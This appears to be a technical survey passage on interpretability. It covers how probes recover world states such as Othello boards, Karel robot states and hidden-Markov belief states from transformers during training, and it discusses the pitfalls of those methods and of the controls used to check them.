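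The mixed networks in MetaOthello used separate directions for standard Othello and NoMidFlip mainly for squares whose contents often differed between the two games. A list of moves can be legal in both games but lead to different boards. For each square, Chawla and colleagues calculated how often the contents differed and measured how far apart the network's directions for that square were in the two games. At layer 8, the frequency of these differences accounted for 95% of the variation in distance.

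In the mixture of standard Othello and DelFlank, the network had almost no need to track both boards. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal in standard Othello at move 10. On games that were legal in both, probes at layer 5 read the standard board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%, although DelFlank probes were highly accurate on ordinary DelFlank games. The network in effect treated games legal in both as standard Othello, which was almost always correct.

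Chawla and colleagues' work also provides a baseline for comparing checkpoints. In the network trained on standard Othello and Iago, the probe directions for the two games had an average cosine similarity of only 0.03, where 1 means identical directions. After the best rotation, the similarity was 0.98. But shuffled directions rotated the same way reached 0.68, because a rotation in 512 dimensions can bring even mismatched sets of 192 directions fairly close together. A similarity of 0.7 between rotated probes from two checkpoints would therefore be almost no evidence that their directions share a structure.

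### Why a network encodes squares it does not need yet

Many discs in an Othello position have no effect on which moves are legal. Probes still recover these discs better than chance from networks trained only to predict the next legal move, although encoding them does not seem to help with that task. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) traced this to the training signal in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. They call an occupied square useful in a given position if changing the colour of its disc would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise. A square that is useful at move 20 can be useless at move 24.

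The method starts from the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would change the loss. It divides the gradient into three parts according to how each relates to r, a single chosen vector in the residual stream at layer k and sequence position i.

- The direct part comes from the prediction made at position i and passes through r. It rewards information that helps with the very next move.
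- The pre-cached part comes from predictions at later positions and also passes through r, because later positions can attend to position i. It rewards information that will be useful later.
- The shared part does not pass through r at all. It still affects r, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, and a change that helps elsewhere also changes what the network computes at position i.

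To separate the parts, Rofin and colleagues use a stop-gradient. This operation leaves r unchanged while the network makes its predictions but treats it as a constant when the gradient is calculated, so no training signal can pass through it. Let Lⱼ be the loss on the prediction made at position j, and let L̄ⱼ be the same loss with a stop-gradient on r. The two losses have the same value but different gradients:

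Direct = ∇Lᵢ − ∇L̄ᵢ

Pre-cached = Σ (∇Lⱼ − ∇L̄ⱼ), over all j other than i

Shared = Σ ∇L̄ⱼ, over all j

Adding the three parts cancels the L̄ terms and leaves the ordinary gradient. Suppose i is 20 and, for one weight, the loss at position 20 contributes 5 to the gradient, or 3 with the stop-gradient. Later positions contribute 4, or 3 with the stop-gradient. Earlier positions contribute 1 in both cases, since they cannot attend to position 20. The direct part is then 5 − 3 = 2, the pre-cached part is 4 − 3 = 1, and the shared part is 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. They add up to 10, which equals the ordinary gradient, 5 + 4 + 1.

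The next step is to link each part to a board feature. Rofin and colleagues fit a linear probe to the finished network, which gives a direction w for each square at each layer and position. For an input x, they define the feature mismatch between a network with weights θ and the finished network with weights θ\* as

R = ½ (w · r(x; θ) − w · r(x; θ\*))²

The mismatch is zero when the two networks' vectors have the same projection onto w. The influence of a gradient part G is the rate at which R changes as the weights move along G:

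I = ∇R · G

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a positive influence means that this part of the step brings the projection closer to its final value. Rofin and colleagues add up each part's influence over all training steps.

The calculation requires two training runs, because the directions w do not exist until the first run is over. Rofin and colleagues calculate the influences during the second run, which repeats the first exactly, with the same seed and data order. The networks were trained with Adam, an optimiser that smooths the gradient over recent steps and rescales it for each weight. They therefore keep a separate running average for each of the three parts and apply the same rescaling to all of them, so that the parts still add up to the actual step.

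### Results for useful and useless squares

The Othello network in this study had six layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers. It trained for 5,000 steps on 5.12 million random games. To save computation, Rofin and colleagues measured influence only for the 16 central squares and only at every fourth move from the 4th to the 56th. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the summed influence.

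| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct part clearly helps to build the encoding of useful squares, but its effect on useless ones is indistinguishable from zero. The encoding of useless squares comes from the other two parts, mostly the shared one. At the midpoints of the intervals, the shared part contributes 6.4, the pre-cached part 1.8 and the direct part −1.0, for a total of 7.2. The shared part probably contributes so much because a square that is useless in one position is useful in many others, and the same weights compute it in all of them.

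The direct part also explains why useful squares do better than useless ones. The midpoints of the two groups' combined intervals differ by 8.4, and those of their direct intervals by 8.6, while the differences in the other two parts nearly cancel. Consistent with this, probes on the finished network read useful squares more accurately than useless ones at every layer, and the gap widens with depth. Earlier researchers found that Othello networks confuse boards that share the same legal moves. Rofin and colleagues attribute this to the missing direct signal, because such boards differ only in ways that do not affect the next prediction.

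These numbers depend on the choice of target. The measure tracks how far each training step moved the network towards the final checkpoint's direction. Like a frozen probe, it would miss an early encoding of a square at right angles to that direction, and it would attribute the encoding entirely to the later steps that rotated it into place. The target also includes the finished network's mistakes, so a step that made the encoding of a square more accurate than it is at the end of training could lower the score of the part of the network responsible.

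The split between the three parts provides more new information than the combined row. Rofin and colleagues approximate the total influence as proportional to the mismatch at the start of training, which is the distance between the first projection and the last. A higher total for useful squares therefore shows little more than that the finished network encodes them more strongly.

The sums also don't show when the influence developed. A direct influence of 7.6 could have built up in the first 200 steps or over all 5,000. Rofin and colleagues plot influence against training time for one feature of a small language model, a word's position within a children's story. The pre-cached part began to matter only partway through training, which they take as a hint that a new circuit was forming. The same plot for Othello squares would come close to the missing training curve. Rofin and colleagues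 also compared stages of the game and found that the direct part seemed to lose importance relative to the pre-cached part in later moves. Those results were noisy, and they call for more experiments. The intervals also come from a single training run, so they do not cover differences between seeds.

### Training without a signal from later moves

Attribution estimates what each part of the gradient contributed, but removing a part and training again tests this more directly. Rofin and colleagues remove the pre-cached part with myopic training, a method taken from earlier work on whether language models plan ahead. Each position can still attend to earlier ones, but its loss sends no gradient back to them. The vector at move 20 is therefore not trained to hold information that is useful only at move 30.

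The myopic Othello network trained much less stably and never matched the ordinary one, and probes recovered far less of the board from it. These effects are larger than the pre-cached part's small influence in the table might suggest, because the table covers only the squares' final directions, and computing those directions takes several stages. An early layer may have to store something at one position that is useful only to a later layer at another position. Myopic training removes the incentive to store it, which impairs every later computation that depends on it.

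Rofin and colleagues showed this with a simpler task. A two-layer network read ten random tokens and then had to output the token that had most often followed "A". The first layer has to mark every token that comes right after an "A", although the mark does not help predict the next random token. Ordinary networks got the first answer right 99% of the time and myopic ones 76%. In an easier task, where the answer was the most common token, myopic networks did as well as ordinary ones because a single attention layer is enough.

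They also removed the shared part in these toy tasks by using one set of weights for the first ten positions and another for the rest. Probes had the most trouble finding the relevant feature among the random tokens when both the shared and pre-cached parts were missing, and restoring either part made the feature easier to find.

For Othello, the myopic result shows that the signal from later moves matters to the board encoding as a whole, but it does not establish that the signal matters to each square separately. The myopic network also predicted moves less accurately, so some of its loss in probe accuracy may come from poorer training overall.

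### The order in which a chess model learns to move

The clearest published account of the order in which a model learns a board game concerns the model's behaviour. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on about 525 million chess positions to predict the move preferred by Stockfish, a strong chess program. The transformer chose from 1,968 possible moves, and nothing prevented it from choosing an illegal one.

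This network's input was a line of text that listed the pieces on each row of the board and whose turn it was. Because the input already contained the position, a probe for it could succeed even on an untrained network. The study used only the network's output, not probes, to measure how its use of the board developed.

Mészáros and colleagues describe three stages:

1. The network learns to move its own pieces. At the start, its probabilities are spread almost evenly over all moves. Partway through training, they concentrate on moves that start from squares occupied by its own side.
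2. It learns to find one legal move, so that its top-ranked choice obeys the rules.
3. It learns to identify all the legal moves, as the total probability on legal moves approaches 1.

The evidence for the first stage is thin. Mészáros and colleagues illustrate it with heat maps of a single puzzle at three points in training. In the middle heat map, the network favours its own black pieces and has also stopped selecting a blocked pawn. By the end, it selects a knight. They do not report an average over many positions, so the timing of this stage relative to the others is uncertain.

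The other two stages were identified from averages over 1,000 ordinary puzzles and 1,000 unusual ones, which contained combinations of pieces left out of the training data, such as three white queens. In both stages, the network succeeded on ordinary positions before unusual ones. It changed most early in a run of 10 million steps, then improved slowly. By the end, its top-ranked move was legal in 100% of the ordinary puzzles and 99.6% of the unusual ones.

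However, the order of the second and third stages follows largely from how they are measured. A typical position has about 30 legal moves. If these share 97% of the probability, at least one must have more than 3% and no illegal move can, so the top-ranked move must be legal. But a legal move can also rank first with a probability of 5% while illegal moves share most of the rest. Any network that learned the rules gradually would therefore pass the second test before the third.

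The third test also doesn't require the network to find every legal move, since putting all its probability on one legal move would earn a perfect score. This network trained on a single best move per position. The rising total shows that it stopped giving probability to illegal moves. Othello-GPT's training required more, because its games were random and it could reach the lowest possible loss only by giving every legal move equal probability.

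## Program states in a model trained on Karel code

Computer programs also have exact world states, because experimenters can calculate how each instruction changes the machine that runs it. In *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), Jin and Rinard trained a language model on short programs and probed it at regular intervals during training, which nobody seems to have done for Othello. For a 2024 revision of the study, they trained a new model on longer programs. The three phases of training reported below come from that revision.

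### The programs

Karel is a teaching language from the 1970s in which a program steers a robot around a grid. Jin and Rinard left out loops and conditions and kept five instructions:

- *move* takes the robot one space forward, unless an obstacle is in the way.
- *turnLeft* and *turnRight* turn it by 90 degrees.
- *putMarker* and *pickMarker* add or remove a marker on the robot's space.

Each training sample was a random program of 6 to 10 instructions, preceded by five input-output examples. Each example paired an 8×8 starting grid with the grid that results from running the program on it, and each space on a grid was one token. The training data did not include the grids between input and output, so it showed where the robot started and finished but not where it was after, say, the third instruction.

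The model was a transformer with 350 million parameters, trained from random weights on 2.5 billion tokens in 76,000 batches. To test it, Jin and Rinard gave it five input-output examples and had it write a program, always taking the most probable next token. They counted a program as correct if it produced the right output for all five inputs, even if it differed from the program that generated the examples. By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs were correct.

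The training loss would have been a poor measure of this progress. Each example has ten grids, which take up 640 tokens, and a program of at most 10 tokens, so less than 2% of the tokens belong to the program. The program's instructions are also hard to predict, because random programs contain pointless steps, such as a left turn followed by a right turn. In both versions of the study, the model never fitted the training programs closely, even as more of its own programs became correct. It came to write shorter programs than those in its training data.

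### Measuring the robot's state

Jin and Rinard took a snapshot of the model every 4,000 batches, or about every 5% of training. At each snapshot, the model wrote programs for a large set of input-output examples. Before each instruction, the researchers averaged the model's hidden states over all layers into one vector of 1,024 numbers. They then ran the program up to and including that instruction to find the robot's true state.

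This "current" state therefore depends on an instruction that the model has not yet generated. A probe can predict it reliably only if the vector also indicates what the model is about to generate. Averaging over layers avoids having to choose a single layer, but it dilutes information encoded in only a few layers and hides any movement of information between layers.

The probes predicted the robot's position, its direction and whether it was facing an obstacle. Jin and Rinard trained fresh probes of three types at each snapshot: linear, with one hidden layer, and with two. They combined the three accuracies by taking the geometric mean:

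score = (position × direction × obstacle)^(1/3)

The geometric mean gives more weight to the weakest result than an ordinary average does. For the finished model's state after one instruction, linear probes scored 85.0% on position, 46.7% on direction and 73.7% on obstacles, which gives a geometric mean of 66.4% and an ordinary average of 68.5%. A combined score does not show which feature developed first, and it can hide large differences between probes. The probe with two hidden layers scored 89.1% on direction, so the model did encode direction, but mostly not in a linear form.

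The finished model had not simply memorised these states. Every training program had at least six instructions, so the training data never included the result of running a shorter one. Yet the probe with two hidden layers was about as accurate on direction after one to five instructions (87% to 89%) as after six (88%).

### Three phases

Jin and Rinard divide the training run into three phases.

| Share of training | Programs the model writes | Share correct |
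|---|---|---|
| 0–50% | Repetitive, with few distinct programs | About 10% |
| 50–75% | Varied, but mostly wrong | Rises to about 25% |
| 75–100% | Varied and increasingly correct | Rises to 92.4% |

They call the first phase babbling and say that the model learns syntax in the second and semantics, the meaning of the instructions, in the third. In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Jin compares the sequence to a child learning to speak.

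There is almost no syntax to learn because, without loops and conditions, any sequence of the five instructions is a valid program. In the middle phase, the model mainly learned to write programs that looked like those in its training data.

### Why early probe scores were misleading

Probe scores were already high during the babbling phase, when the model could solve few of the tasks. This is because Jin and Rinard probed the model on programs it had generated itself, and at that stage it generated only a few different ones.

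Suppose a model responds to every prompt with eight right turns. The robot stays in its starting space and rotates a quarter turn with each instruction, so a probe can work out its state from the starting grid and the number of instructions so far. The model may encode both even if it has not learned what the instructions do. Once the model writes varied programs, the probe has to account for many different routes, so the same score is harder to reach.

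The floor described earlier changes between snapshots. An early high score can make a representation seem to form earlier than it does. Later, the score can stay flat or fall while the representation improves, because the test is also getting harder.

The same problem can affect comparisons between finished models. *CodeRL+* (2025), which proposes training models with rewards for code that executes correctly, compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter code model by probing each for the values of variables in code it had written. If one version wrote simpler code, its variables might be easier to predict, so its probe error could be lower even if its representations were no better.

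Every snapshot could instead be probed on the same set of programs, but if those programs are random, the model cannot reliably predict the next instruction, so a probe could not fully recover the "current" state even from a perfect representation. By the end of training, Jin and Rinard's probes did better on programs the model generated than on the random programs used to create the test examples.

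### Reassigning the meanings of instructions

To account for the changing test, Jin and Rinard added a control at every snapshot. They kept the model's programs and activations but changed what the instructions meant, ran the programs again under the new meanings, and trained a new probe to predict the resulting states. Unlike standard control tasks, which assign labels at random, this control preserves the way each state follows from the one before.

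The control separates two explanations for a high score. If the vectors contain only the starting grid and a list of instructions, the probe must be running the program itself and should do so about equally well under either set of meanings. If the vectors contain the robot's actual state, the original probe only has to read it, while the new probe has to convert it into a different state. The gap between the two scores is therefore evidence that the model represents the original state.

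The study used two sets of new meanings. One, the flip version, swaps left and right turns. If a robot facing north receives *turnRight* and then *move*, it ends up one space east under the original meanings and one space west under the flipped ones. Unless an obstacle gets in the way, the flipped route mirrors the original.

The adversarial version changes more. It redefines the two marker instructions as turns and shuffles the meanings of the other three, so four of the five instructions turn the robot, up from two.

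During the babbling phase, flipped states were as easy to predict as original ones, so the gap between them was close to zero. The gap was still about zero in the middle phase and became clearly positive only around the start of the final phase. The early signal therefore came from the easy test. The adversarial version was less useful for timing. Its gap fluctuated widely during babbling and was often negative, probably because some repetitive programs produce simpler routes under the adversarial meanings.

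By the end of training, the original score for the current state exceeded the control score by the following number of percentage points.

| New meanings | Linear probe | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 5.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Adversarial | 10.1 | 12.4 | 6.2 |

The flip gap shrinks as the probe becomes more powerful. One would expect this if the model represents the original state, since a nonlinear probe can more easily convert a position and direction into their mirror image. But it also means that the control with the clearest timing has the smallest gap.

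Jin and Rinard also ran a test that used the same programs at every snapshot. They fed the model the original random programs and replaced all the output grids in the prompt with empty ones. For the state one instruction back, which does not depend on an unknown next step, the linear probe scored 60.5% at the end of training. The gap was 9.1 points for the adversarial version and 0.7 for the flip version. Both gaps grew with the share of correct programs over the second half of training. With nonlinear probes, however, the flip gap was at most 0.3 points and showed no significant trend. The prompts were unlike anything in the training data, so the test may understate what the model represents in normal use.

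### Problems with the control

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, point out two flaws in their earlier control. First, the prompt contained the output grids, which the model's programs were meant to produce under the original meanings of the instructions. The vectors could therefore contain clues about the original route that had no counterpart under the new meanings. Second, the adversarial version may have scored lower simply because it was harder, since more of its instructions move or turn the robot.

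For a fairer comparison, they probed what appears to be the same model on random programs of 1 to 15 instructions and replaced each output grid in the prompt with a copy of the input grid. They exchanged meanings only among *move*, *turnLeft* and *turnRight*, which kept the task equally difficult.

This version relies on a symmetry argument. The ideal test would be to train a second model in a world where the instructions have different meanings and check whether it represents the original states less well, but that would take a lot of compute. Because the programs are random, swapping the meanings of two instructions has the same effect as swapping their names. A model trained in the swapped world and probed for the original states should therefore score the same as the existing model probed for the swapped states, so training a second probe is enough.

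The gaps were positive for all three types of probe by the end of training. The table gives approximate results for the nonlinear probes.

| State probed | Score, one / two hidden layers | Gap in points, one / two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| After 6–10 instructions | 48% / 51% | 12 / 15 |
| After 1–5 or 11–15 instructions | 52% / 58% | 4 / 7 |

The probes scored higher on states after 1–5 or 11–15 instructions, which had never appeared as outputs in training, than on states that had, but less of that score reflected what the model had learned. Ranking the two groups by raw score alone would therefore put them in the wrong order.

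Swapping only left and right turns gave a gap that fluctuated around zero. Jin and Rinard attribute this to how similar a route is to its mirror image, and they argue that one valid control with a positive gap is enough to show that the model learned something about the original states. That argument is reasonable for the finished model but less reassuring about when the representations formed, because the clearest evidence that the early signal was false also came from a left-right flip, in a test that had the first of the two flaws.

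### Was it a phase transition?

The 2023 version reports that the probe's ability to read the state "undergoes a phase transition during training". In physics, a phase transition is a change from one phase, a range of conditions over which a system's properties change smoothly, to another, as when water freezes. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, apply the idea to neural networks. They call a capability emergent if performance improves nonlinearly, several tasks improve together, and the improvement coincides with the model learning some structure in the data. In their experiments, models trained on an artificial language learned its grammar and the rules about which words can go together, and performance on narrower tasks then rose suddenly.

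The Karel results only partly meet these conditions. The share of correct programs rose nonlinearly, gaining 67 of its 82 percentage points in the last quarter of training. The flip gap is a plausible measure of the underlying structure, since it was near zero early on and positive at the end. But the model had only one task, writing programs, so no other tasks could improve at the same time.

The change was not especially abrupt either. If straight lines connect the reported values of 10%, 25% and 92.4%, the share of correct programs completes 10% of its total rise at 64% of training and 90% at 97%, so w is about 0.33. The real curve may have been steeper in places, but this is hard to check with only about five snapshots in the last quarter of training. Jin and Rinard describe the probe scores in that phase as increasing steadily.

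The scoring rule probably exaggerates the late rise, as it does for whole Othello boards. If a program needs eight correct instructions and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability, that probability must be 75% for 10% of programs to be correct, 84% for 25% and 99% for 92.4%. Accuracy per instruction would then rise by 9 points in the middle phase and 15 in the last, while the share of correct programs would rise by 15 and 67 points. This is only an illustration, because real errors are not independent and several different programs can solve the same task.

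The learning rate may also have affected the timing. It rose during the first 3,000 batches and then fell linearly, on course to reach zero at batch 80,000. During the last phase, it fell from 30% of its peak to 5%. Networks often improve as the learning rate falls, because each update disturbs the weights less. A longer run with the same peak might have entered the last phase at a different batch or percentage of training, so this run doesn't establish that models generally learn meaning in the last quarter of training.

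### What the correlations support

Jin and Rinard compared the probe scores with the share of correct programs over the second half of training and found R² values of about 0.82 to 0.90. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to another explains. The reported p-values imply that each regression used about nine snapshots.

These values show that the probe score and the share of correct programs rose together, but any two quantities that rise over the same period tend to be correlated. With linear interpolation between the reported shares, the training step alone gives an R² of about 0.91 over nine evenly spaced snapshots. The probe score therefore predicts the share of correct programs no better than the training step does. A stronger test would check whether the two move together from one snapshot to the next after the overall trend is removed, or whether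 both rise early in some runs and late in others.

The gap between original and reassigned meanings rules out more alternative explanations than the raw score does, because it removes most of the effect of the easy early test. But the gap also rises over the second half of training, so its correlation with correct programs has the same weakness as the raw score's.

Even a perfect correlation would not show that the model uses the robot's state to choose its instructions. Rinard told MIT News that the experiments were not designed to test this. Experimenters could test it directly with an intervention, for example by changing the encoded direction from north to east halfway through a program and checking whether the model's remaining instructions fit a robot facing east.

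The 2023 version provides some evidence that the finished model's vectors encode part of its plan as well as a record of the past. Its probes predicted only the robot's direction, including the direction after instructions that the model had not yet written. Three of the five instructions leave the direction unchanged, so guessing from the current direction alone gives at most 62.2% accuracy one instruction later and 40.7% two instructions later. When a probe had read the current direction correctly, it predicted those future directions with 68.4% and 61.0% accuracy. These results do not establish how the model arrives at any such plan.

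That earlier model is also the closest thing to a second run. It was trained on a million programs of 1 to 8 instructions, averaging 2.5, and by the end 96.4% of the programs it generated were correct. Its probe score started at chance level, 25%, and rose with the share of correct programs throughout training (R² of 0.968). This supports the finding that the representation and the ability develop over the same period. It cannot confirm the timing of the three phases, because the programs, the length of training and the probed features all differed between the two runs.

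It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond small grids and five instructions. Ravulapalli and Chadha probed code models for the value a variable would have after a program ran, but their probes did no better than a baseline that picked from the values already in the prompt.

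## Belief states in models trained on hidden Markov processes

In the Othello and Karel studies, the inputs determine the world state exactly, but the tokens in many other sequences leave it uncertain, so a network can at most encode the probability of each state. Hidden Markov processes generate the simplest sequences of this kind. Researchers can calculate the correct probabilities after any series of tokens, and one study has compared them with a network's activations thousands of times during training.

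### Hidden Markov processes and belief states

A hidden Markov process has a set of hidden states and a set of tokens. At each step it moves to a randomly chosen state, possibly the one it is already in, and emits a token. The probabilities depend only on the current state. An observer sees only the tokens.

One matrix T(x) for each token x describes the whole process. The entry of T(x) in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j.

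A belief state is the probability distribution over hidden states that an ideal observer, who knows these matrices, holds after seeing the tokens so far. If the row vector η is the current belief and the next token is x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

Here **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the entries in the numerator, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. The denominator is also the probability the observer gave to x before seeing it, so the belief state contains everything needed to predict the next token. Before the first token, the probability the observer gives to each state is the long-run share of time the process spends in it.

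To predict a hidden Markov process well, a network has to learn the rules of the process during training. It also has to infer which state the process is probably in within each sequence. A checkpoint study measures how well the network infers the state at each stage of learning the rules.

### The Mess3 process

Most of the work on training uses a process called Mess3. It has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C, and each state emits one token more often than the other two. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x and otherwise stays where it is. It then emits the most likely token for its current state with probability α and each of the other two tokens with probability (1 − α)/2. The usual settings are x = 0.05 and α = 0.85, so the process stays in the same state 90% of the time.

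The matrix for token A is

| | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From state 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| From state 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| From state 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

The first entry is 0.9 × 0.85, the probability of staying in state 1 and emitting its favourite token.

The observer starts by giving each state a probability of one third. If the first token is A, multiplying by the matrix gives (0.283, 0.025, 0.025), and dividing by the sum of 0.333 gives a belief of (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the second token is also A, the multiplication gives (0.657, 0.0085, 0.0085), and dividing by the sum of 0.674 gives about (0.975, 0.013, 0.013).

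| Tokens so far | Belief | Probability that the next token is A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| A | 0.850, 0.075, 0.075 | 0.674, 0.163, 0.163 |
| A, A | 0.975, 0.013, 0.013 | 0.756, 0.122, 0.122 |
| A, B | 0.355, 0.593, 0.052 | 0.348, 0.504, 0.148 |
| B, A | 0.593, 0.355, 0.052 | 0.504, 0.348, 0.148 |

The last two rows differ because the process may have changed state between the tokens, so the later token is better evidence of its current state. For the same reason, the observer never becomes certain. Even an endless run of As raises the probability of state 1 to only about 0.989.

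Three probabilities that add up to one correspond to a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. Seeing an A moves every point towards the first corner, which shrinks the triangle to a smaller one. State 1 has a probability of at least 0.374 everywhere in the smaller triangle, because that is its probability after an A if the observer was previously certain of another state. B and C shrink the triangle towards the other two corners in the same way.

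The three smaller triangles partly overlap, but they leave a gap in the middle, where no state has a probability as high as 0.374. The next token shrinks this whole pattern, including the gap, towards one of the corners. After two tokens, the belief must lie in one of nine smaller triangles, and after ten tokens, in one of 59,049. Each step adds smaller copies of the pattern inside the existing ones, so the reachable beliefs form a fractal, a shape that repeats at ever finer scales.

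### The fractal in a transformer

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on ten-token Mess3 sequences. The model had four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream, and it trained for a million steps, with 64 new sequences at each step. The training data did not include the hidden states or the beliefs.

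They then ran every possible sequence through the network, recorded the residual stream after the last layer, and used linear regression to find the matrix W and constant c that best satisfied

b ≈ Wa + c

where a is the vector of activations and b is the correct belief. This is a linear probe whose target is a set of probabilities instead of a category. When they plotted its outputs in the triangle, the fractal appeared in considerable detail. The mean squared error was about 0.0004.

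To see how this encoding developed, they repeated the regression at several stages of training. The fine detail was missing early on and emerged gradually as the regression error fell, and lower error coincided with lower prediction loss. An earlier forum post with the same title includes an animation of this. The projected points continue to wobble after training has converged because each batch still changes the weights slightly, but the fractal stays intact.

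A regression with 64 inputs might produce a convincing fractal by chance, so Shai and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they shuffled the beliefs among the input sequences, so the targets still formed the same fractal but no longer matched their sequences. The regression then mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle, as expected, because the average belief is the best guess when the activations carry no information about the target. In the second, they fitted the regression on 20% of the sequences and tested it on the rest. The error was similar to that of the regression fitted on all the sequences.

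These controls rule out an accidental fit, but they don't show how much of the belief a probe could recover from the recent tokens alone. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, measured this baseline for processes with four hidden states and six tokens. He trained 15 small transformers, five at each of three difficulty levels, set by how clearly the tokens revealed the state. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.78. The table gives the average divergence between the probes' outputs and the true beliefs, where lower is better.

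| Do tokens reveal the state? | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| Moderately | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Poorly | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

Training made no reliable difference to R², and a list of the last four tokens predicted beliefs as well as the trained network did, or better. A high R² is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to calculate beliefs. The result does not carry over directly to Mess3, where the error did fall during training. Abdullah X also stopped training once a network's loss came within 0.02 nats of the minimum, and with longer training the networks might have done better than the token list. A Mess3 training curve would still be easier to interpret if it also showed the error obtained from recent tokens alone.

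### What the regression error measures

In Mess3, a belief and the next-token probabilities contain the same information in almost the same form. With the usual settings,

P(next token is A) = 0.114 + 0.659 × P(state 1)

and the same formula links B to state 2 and C to state 3. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, point out that no linear probe can distinguish the two. A Mess3 probe may therefore be reading the network's prediction of the next token, not a separate representation of the hidden state.

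However, accurate prediction alone does not guarantee that a model encodes beliefs linearly. A transformer's final readout is linear, but the softmax that follows exponentiates its outputs to produce probabilities. The final activations of a perfect predictor must therefore encode the logarithms of the next-token probabilities linearly, whereas beliefs are linear in the probabilities themselves. A probe given only the logarithms would recover a bent version of the fractal.

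Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested whether Shai and colleagues' trained network uses the directions that linear regression finds. They shifted the network's activations until the regression predicted a chosen belief, then compared the network's output with the next-token probabilities that this belief implies. They repeated the test with ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and with Distributed Alignment Search, which selects directions by the effect of intervening on them rather than by how well they predict beliefs.

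| Method | Error in reading beliefs | Error in output after intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Distributed Alignment Search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression read the beliefs about 40 times more accurately than ridge regression, but moving the activations along its directions had almost no effect on the output. The cause lies in how regression assigns weights. For any one of the principal directions in which the activations vary, the weight is

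w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Ordinary regression has λ = 0, so a direction in which the activations barely vary can receive an enormous weight even if it is only faintly related to the beliefs. In this network, 91.5% of the probe's squared weight fell on a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, which may be little more than rounding error. The problem was not limited to that direction, since a search through the seven most heavily weighted ones found none that affected the output.

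The problem did not show up on held-out data, where ordinary regression still read the beliefs about ten times more accurately than ridge regression. The two methods that did control the output both produced visibly distorted fractals. The distortion would make sense if the directions the network uses encode something closer to log-probabilities, but Emneby and colleagues did not test this.

In checkpoint studies, the error of an ordinary regression can therefore fall because beliefs become readable from low-variance directions that the network does not use. Repeating the ridge regression and the intervention at each checkpoint would show when the network starts using its encoding of beliefs, and whether the late refinement of the fractal affects its predictions.

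### RRXOR: different beliefs, same next token

Shai and colleagues also trained a transformer on the Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR) process, in which the next-token probabilities do not determine the belief state. The process produces bits in groups of three. The first two are random, and the third is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. No bit is correlated with any other single bit, so a predictor that considers earlier bits one at a time can do no better than guess.

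An observer who joins partway through has to work out where the groups begin as well as what the current group contains. The process has five hidden states, and the observer can reach 36 different beliefs about them. Many of these beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next bit. For example, if the observer knows they have just seen the first bit of a group, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first was. But the second and third bits will match if the first was 0 and differ if it was 1, so an observer who ignored the first bit would predict the third less accurately.

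Shai and colleagues found that linear regression did not recover the 36 beliefs from any single layer of the trained network, including the final one, but did recover them from the concatenated activations of all the layers. The readout uses the final layer only to compute next-token probabilities, so by that layer the network can discard distinctions between beliefs that don't affect those probabilities.

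They then measured how far apart the regression placed each pair of beliefs. Distances between the true beliefs explained these recovered distances well (R² = 0.95), while distances between the corresponding next-token probabilities explained them poorly (R² = 0.31). In Mess3, as expected, both matched the recovered distances.

The RRXOR result is better evidence than the Mess3 result that training on next-token prediction can lead a model to encode information about the hidden state beyond what it needs to predict the next token. However, joining the layers' activations gives the regression several times as many inputs, and there are at most 2,046 different sequences of one to ten bits, so an untrained network with its layers joined in the same way would be a useful comparison. Shai and colleagues found that the RRXOR regression error fell along with the prediction loss, which suggests that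 the encoding depends on training.

A transformer can also solve RRXOR perfectly without encoding the beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues mention one whose weights a researcher set by hand.

Probing only the final layer of an RRXOR network would reveal no belief encoding at any checkpoint. If the encoding were in a single layer early in training and later spread across several, probing only that first layer would make the spread look like a loss.

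### Sixteen runs of ten million steps

A few checkpoints can show that an encoding improved, but not how its rate of improvement changed during training. Farrugia-Roberts (2026) measured this for Mess3 in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*. He trained 16 transformers from different seeds for 10 million steps each, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues did. His architecture was almost the same as theirs, with four layers and about 142,000 parameters. Each batch contained 64 newly generated sequences, so a network could not improve by memorising examples.

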